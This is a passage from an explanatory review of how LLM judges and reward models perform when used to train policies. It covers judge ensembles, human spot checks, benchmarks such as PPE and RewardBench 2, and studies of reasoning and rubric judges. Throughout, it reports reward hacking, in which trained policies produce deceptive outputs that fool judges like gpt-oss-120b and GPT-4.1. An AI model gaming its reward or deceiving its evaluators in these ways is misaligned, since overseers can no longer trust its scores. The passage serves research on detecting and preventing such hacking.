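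Retraining a judge works only if the new labels come from people, an exact checker or a model that the policy hasn't learned to fool. If Liu and colleagues had retrained their judges on the Llama policy's late outputs, using labels from gpt-oss-120b, the judges would have learned to score the deceptive outputs highly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of a similar outcome, in which the policy and the judge converge on a form of hacking that is harder to detect.

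### Length controls

Length controls such as NVIDIA's limit one well-known bias but don't address other biases. In one of Wang's experiments, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens and the others 183, so a length penalty would have made little difference.

Arena-Hard's style control, which adjusts scores for length and formatting, didn't expose Liu and colleagues' policies either.

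| Model | Creative writing, raw → adjusted | Hard prompts, raw → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama policy, pointwise 4B judge | 85.6% → 89.6% | 34.4% → 39.1% |
| Llama policy, pairwise 8B judge | 99.2% → 90.8% | 97.2% → 86.2% |
| o3 | 89.3% → 92.4% | 80.8% → 86.8% |

The adjustment lowered the second policy's scores by 8 to 11 points, but that policy still matched o3. It raised the first policy's scores, so style contributed little to that policy's success.

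### Several judges

Using several judges should help when they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept a certain kind of bad response 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will accept it only 0.1% of the time. If they share a weakness, the figure stays near 10%. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) made an early case for combining scalar reward models in this way.

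The evidence on whether judges share weaknesses is mixed. Lyu and colleagues found that judges differed widely in which patterns they accepted, and Wang found large differences between model families. But the outputs that fooled gpt-oss-120b also fooled GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges or prompts, along with adversarial training, but didn't test either. A panel should at least include different model families, and developers should keep one judge out of training to check the results, though that judge can also be fooled, as GPT-4.1 was.

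### Human checks

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reading the outputs revealed what none of the scores had shown. If a behaviour appears in 5% of responses, a reader who checks just 60 at random has about a 95% chance of seeing it. Reading has to continue throughout training, because the policies in this experiment changed quickly after hundreds of uneventful steps. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise argues for testing a reward on the responses that the policy generates during training, because a fixed test set can't show how the reward handles new behaviour.

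People catch a response that ignores the request more easily than one with a subtle mistake. The policy in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* wrote abstracts for medical research grants that fooled human experts as well as language models. Although the policy was meant to fool them, its success shows that a quick expert reading may not be enough for specialised text. Graders need time to check the claims, and tools such as the search engines and code execution that Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators used.

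## Does a higher benchmark score mean a better trained model?

Judges that score very badly on a benchmark tend to train bad policies, but among reasonably accurate judges, the one with the highest score often doesn't train the best policy. Benchmark scores are much better at predicting the results of best-of-n sampling, because the judge then only has to choose among finished responses.

### Human votes on the trained models

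The most direct test is in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark called PPE. One part of PPE has 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The other has questions with checkable answers and 32 responses to each question from the same model.

Researchers tested whether PPE predicts training results by training nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with labels from a different scalar reward model. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked response became the preferred example for DPO, and the rejected example came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for all nine reward models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

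| Reward model that supplied the labels | Accuracy on PPE's checkable questions | Arena rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.60 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| No further training | – | 1178 |
| Skywork (Llama) 8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork (Gemma) 27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.63 | 1173 |
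| Nemotron-4 340B | 0.61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The largest came last, and the 7B InternLM2 model was less accurate on these questions than the 20B version but trained a clearly better policy. The ratings are also close together. The best and worst policies are 44 points apart, which means the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time.

The accuracies in the table correlate with the ratings at about 0.6. Accuracy on the human votes correlated more strongly, and the paper reports a 77% correlation for its evaluations overall. This is a correlation coefficient of 0.77, not the share of the time that PPE picks the better reward model. With only nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures to find the most predictive ones, which makes the best result look somewhat better than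 it would on new models.

They also found that a reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots correctly had almost no correlation with the ratings of the policies it trained. A judge that works well for a leaderboard, as Auto-J did, may therefore be a poor source of rewards. A reward model's score in its weaker categories predicted the results better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy exploits any weak area during training. But the pairs in this experiment were fixed in advance, so a simpler explanation is that the reward model mislabeled part of the training data in its weak areas.

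Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. This is weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems, because the researchers had chosen reward models that already scored well on it, and small differences between high scores are mostly noise.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did without human votes so that they could make many more comparisons. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

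For each pair, they optimised one policy against the copy and another against the "true" model, and compared the gains in true score:

(score after training on the copy − starting score) / (score after training on the truth − starting score)

If the policy starts at 2.0 and reaches 5.0 with the true model and 4.1 with the copy, the result is 0.7, so the copy delivered 70% of the gain achieved with the true model.

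The copies' accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with results from best-of-n sampling and at 0.64 with results from PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Copies with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies. Under PPO, the policy trained with the most accurate copy had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, where always finishing second would give 0.50.

In the simple case that Gao and colleagues worked out, where the judge's error is random and independent of quality, this shouldn't happen. Accuracy *p* would then fix the share of any gain in score that is real:

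real share = sin²(π(p − ½))

At an accuracy of 70%, 35% of a gain would be real, and at 80%, 65% would be. Wen and colleagues compared their best-of-n results with this relationship and found clear exceptions. When one model supplied the true scores, more optimisation hardly ever lowered them, but when another model did, the true score eventually fell for nearly every copy.

This is probably because equally accurate judges can make different kinds of errors. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs, so a benchmark scores both at 90%. If the first judge's mistakes are scattered, they largely cancel out over thousands of updates. If the second judge is wrong whenever a response praises itself, its mistakes all push the policy in the same direction, and soon every response praises itself. Wen and colleagues created their flawed models by flipping labels at random, which should produce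 mostly scattered errors, so real judges of equal accuracy may differ even more.

Measuring accuracy with five responses per prompt instead of two raised its rank correlation with PPO results from 0.64 to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the measure. Testing whether the reward model could tell the best responses from average ones was useful for PPO, while testing whether it could tell average responses from poor ones was more informative for best-of-n sampling. This makes sense because reinforcement learning moves the policy further towards the responses the judge rates highest, so mistakes in rating those responses do more harm.

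### Choosing a response and training a policy

Experiments with RewardBench 2 show the same difference between the two uses on a larger scale. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B SFT, an early stage of Ai2's open model, to generate 16 responses to each question from seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the responses it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy or quality of the responses they selected.

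This is a strong result but a fairly easy one to get, partly because the two tasks are similar. A reward model picks the best of four responses in the benchmark and the best of 16 in the experiment. The 113 models also included many weak ones, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation more likely.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu model with PPO. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained policies to about the same level, near the 60.3 of a version of Tülu trained with DPO. Within that range, almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference. (The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several runs, which may hide some differences in reliability.)

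Some reward models with high scores did much worse than this. Results fell most when the reward model and the policy had different origins. The policy was a Tülu model, and the unsuccessful reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both descend from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

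A judge does not always need to share an origin with the policy it trains. InternLM2 7B has a different origin from Llama, yet it trained one of the best policies in the PPE experiment. NVIDIA's judges built on Qwen also improved Nemotron policies. These cases differ in algorithm and size, and a large judge trained on varied data may depend less on a shared origin.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

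A reward model's accuracy depends only on which response it scores higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Malik and colleagues, argues that its usefulness in training also depends on how much its scores vary across a policy's responses to the same prompt. If the scores hardly vary, the policy learns slowly, even if the model ranks the responses perfectly.

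Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses, and two reward models score them.

| Response | True quality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one of the three wrong, because it prefers response 2 to response 1. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a small first step changes each response's probability in proportion to its score minus the average score. For A, these differences are 0.02, 0 and −0.02, and for B they are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The improvement in expected quality is proportional to

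- A: 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.02
- B: 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

So the policy improves 22 times as fast with B, the less accurate model. With enough training, A would lead to response 1 and B to response 2, so A would produce the better policy. But developers stop training long before a policy has learned everything it can from its rewards.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the two models in the example would instead produce almost the same improvement. Dividing can't help when all the scores are equal, and it also magnifies noise, as it may have done with Xie and colleagues' 8B probe.

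The spread of a judge's scores depends on the responses of the policy being trained, so a judge that trains one policy quickly may train another slowly. A benchmark made of other models' responses can't measure this.

### Reasoning judges and trained policies

The experiments so far used scalar reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar test with judges that produce text. The task was creative writing, and the data came from pairs of Reddit stories in which one had more votes than the other.

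The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the reference judge. It gives a verdict without reasoning, and it agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of unseen pairs. They then used it to relabel about 22,000 other pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on them. They trained the non-reasoning judges to give the verdicts through ordinary fine-tuning, and the reasoning judges through GRPO, with a reward for reaching the right verdict.

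Each judge was then used to train a policy with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories, the judge picks the better story in each pair, and the policy learns from that choice. Training ran for about 460 steps. The reference judge compared the policies' stories to give each version of each policy an Elo rating.

At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the non-reasoning judges on the fixed data. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak rating.

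| Policy | Judge | Non-reasoning judge's lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the ratings. Each setting had only one training run per judge, so nobody knows how much the leads would change if the training were repeated.

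Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by 130 points compared with 60. In a separate comparison of 4B judges, one reasoning judge gave its policy rising ratings between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501, which is the usual pattern of reward hacking. By step 460, a policy trained with an unmodified Qwen3-4B as the judge had overtaken it, with a rating of 542.

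Raychev and colleagues found the same gap between accuracy and usefulness among checkpoints of a single 4B reasoning judge. The checkpoint from step 300 was more accurate than the one from step 250 (82.3% versus 79.2%), but the earlier one trained the better policy. A team that keeps only its most accurate checkpoint could therefore discard one that trains a better policy.

Larger judges helped. With a 4B policy, the non-reasoning 14B judge gave the best result. In a fit to all the settings, each doubling of a non-reasoning judge's size was associated with about 136 more Elo points. The pattern was less regular for reasoning judges, and the 8B judge slightly beat the 14B one.

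All these ratings come from a reference judge that is also a trained model, and it shares a model family and answer format with the judges that did well. To check for bias, the researchers had another Qwen model compare 80 pairs of stories from the best versions of four 4B policies. It chose the policies trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 pairs (52.5%, interval 42% to 63%). The researchers call this inconclusive, but the rating gaps for those policies imply a win rate of about 75%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from bias in the reference judge. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's best policy opened with the same line, which few human readers would reward.

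### Why two studies reached opposite results

Liu and colleagues found the reverse, since only their reasoning judges trained policies that ended with high reference scores, although by deceiving the reference.

One explanation is how the reasoning judges learned. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges also led to reward hacking when they learned through reinforcement learning alone, without first copying the reference's reasoning. The reasoning judges in the October study learned the same way, because their reference doesn't write any reasoning to copy. They also did poorly, so the two studies agree on this point.

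This doesn't yet explain why non-reasoning judges did well in one study and badly in the other, but a broader version of the explanation might. In both studies, the more successful judges reached a verdict in the same way as the reference, with copied reasoning in one study and no reasoning in the other. Such judges may share more of the reference's blind spots. Neither study tested this interpretation, and the studies differ in several other ways.

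| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
| Reference | gpt-oss-120b, prompted, with reasoning | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned, without reasoning |
| Family of the judges | Qwen3, different from the reference | Qwen3, same as the reference |
| Usual verdict | A score from 0 to 9 | The better of two |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
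| Main result | Reference score late in training | Highest reference rating at any point |

The type of verdict is probably not the cause, because Liu and colleagues got the same result when they repeated their experiment with pairwise judges. The length of training may matter more. In their experiment, non-reasoning judges also improved the policies at first, and the large gains from reasoning judges came only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Training in the October study may have stopped while non-reasoning judges were still ahead. This is also uncertain, because steps in the two studies aren't equivalent.

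A direct test would repeat the October experiment with a reference that reasons, train some of the reasoning judges on the reference's reasoning, and have people compare the finished stories.

### Finer scores can matter more than accurate ones

Two papers from September 2026 studied general models prompted to check responses against a rubric. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the judge the same and changed only how it answered. They trained two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b as the judge, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the results.

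In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion as true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, however, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made that judge's verdicts less accurate in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy. Most of the differences between policies were about one or two points out of 100.

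The researchers attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. In their example, six of the eight responses to a question get a reward of 0.8, and the other two get 0.6 and 0. This means 15 of the 28 pairs of responses are tied, or 54%. GRPO can train the model to avoid the two lower-scoring responses but has no way to choose among the other six. Ratings reduced the share of ties in all eight settings. This is the argument about spread in practice, since a slightly less accurate judge can be more useful for training if it tells more responses apart.

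In other cases, accuracy and training results rose or fell together. Having the judge check all the criteria in one call lowered its accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the resulting policies were better in only six of 16 comparisons. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight. The advantage was greatest with the 3B judge, whose critiques may have been bad enough to make its verdicts worse.

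### How accurate does a judge have to be?

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 general models as judges in medicine, law and finance. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as references for measuring the judges' agreement, and also graded the trained policies. The table shows some of the results on difficult HealthBench questions. F1 measures agreement with the references, and 1 is perfect.

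| Judge used in training | F1 | Score of the 8B policy | Score of the 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Plesner and colleagues emphasise that agreement doesn't reliably identify the best judge. The correlation between F1 and the 8B policy's score is only about 0.27 across all 12 judges. It rises to about 0.82 without Qwen3 8B, so agreement was a fairly good guide in this test for the other 11 judges. Training with Qwen3 8B made all three sizes of policy worse than no training, and the researchers don't know why. It may be relevant that Qwen3 8B had failed to give any verdict on 8.2% of the criteria in an earlier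 screening.

Training with LFM2, the judge with the lowest agreement, still improved the 8B policy but ruined the 1.7B one, whose average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one. A weak judge can apparently be good enough to train a policy that already answers well, but can badly damage a weaker one.

The paper's case for cheap judges is convincing within these limits. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 graded tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, and policies trained with Gemma scored on average only 0.01 below those trained with the best judge in each setting. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, and they didn't train a policy with Claude Opus as the judge or test for reward hacking. In the legal and financial tasks, responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every judge, and the references may also have rewarded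 some of that length.

### What to measure before and during training

For best-of-n sampling, a team can rely mostly on accuracy if it measures accuracy on prompts like its own, with several responses to each. Zhang and colleagues found that choosing the best of four responses raised the average score by 7.8 points over a single response, and choosing the best of 40 raised it by 17.2.

For reinforcement learning, a benchmark is useful for ruling out bad judges. Each remaining judge should grade at least eight of the policy's own responses to each of a few hundred prompts. If a trusted grader has labelled the same responses, the team can check how often each judge picks out the best ones and which category of prompts it does worst on. Even without labels, the team can count tied pairs, prompts where every response gets the same reward, and cases where the judge fails to give a verdict. Each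 judge should also grade some responses twice. If the scores for one response vary as much as the scores for different responses, GRPO will mostly learn from noise.

The last step is a short training run with each of the two or three best candidate judges, including an earlier checkpoint of the judge if the team trained it. A grader that had no part in training, backed by human checks, should score the policies at regular intervals, because a comparison at one step can favour a judge whose policy is about to collapse. A team needs about 500 human comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between the best and worst policies in the PPE experiment, where one side wins 56% of the time.
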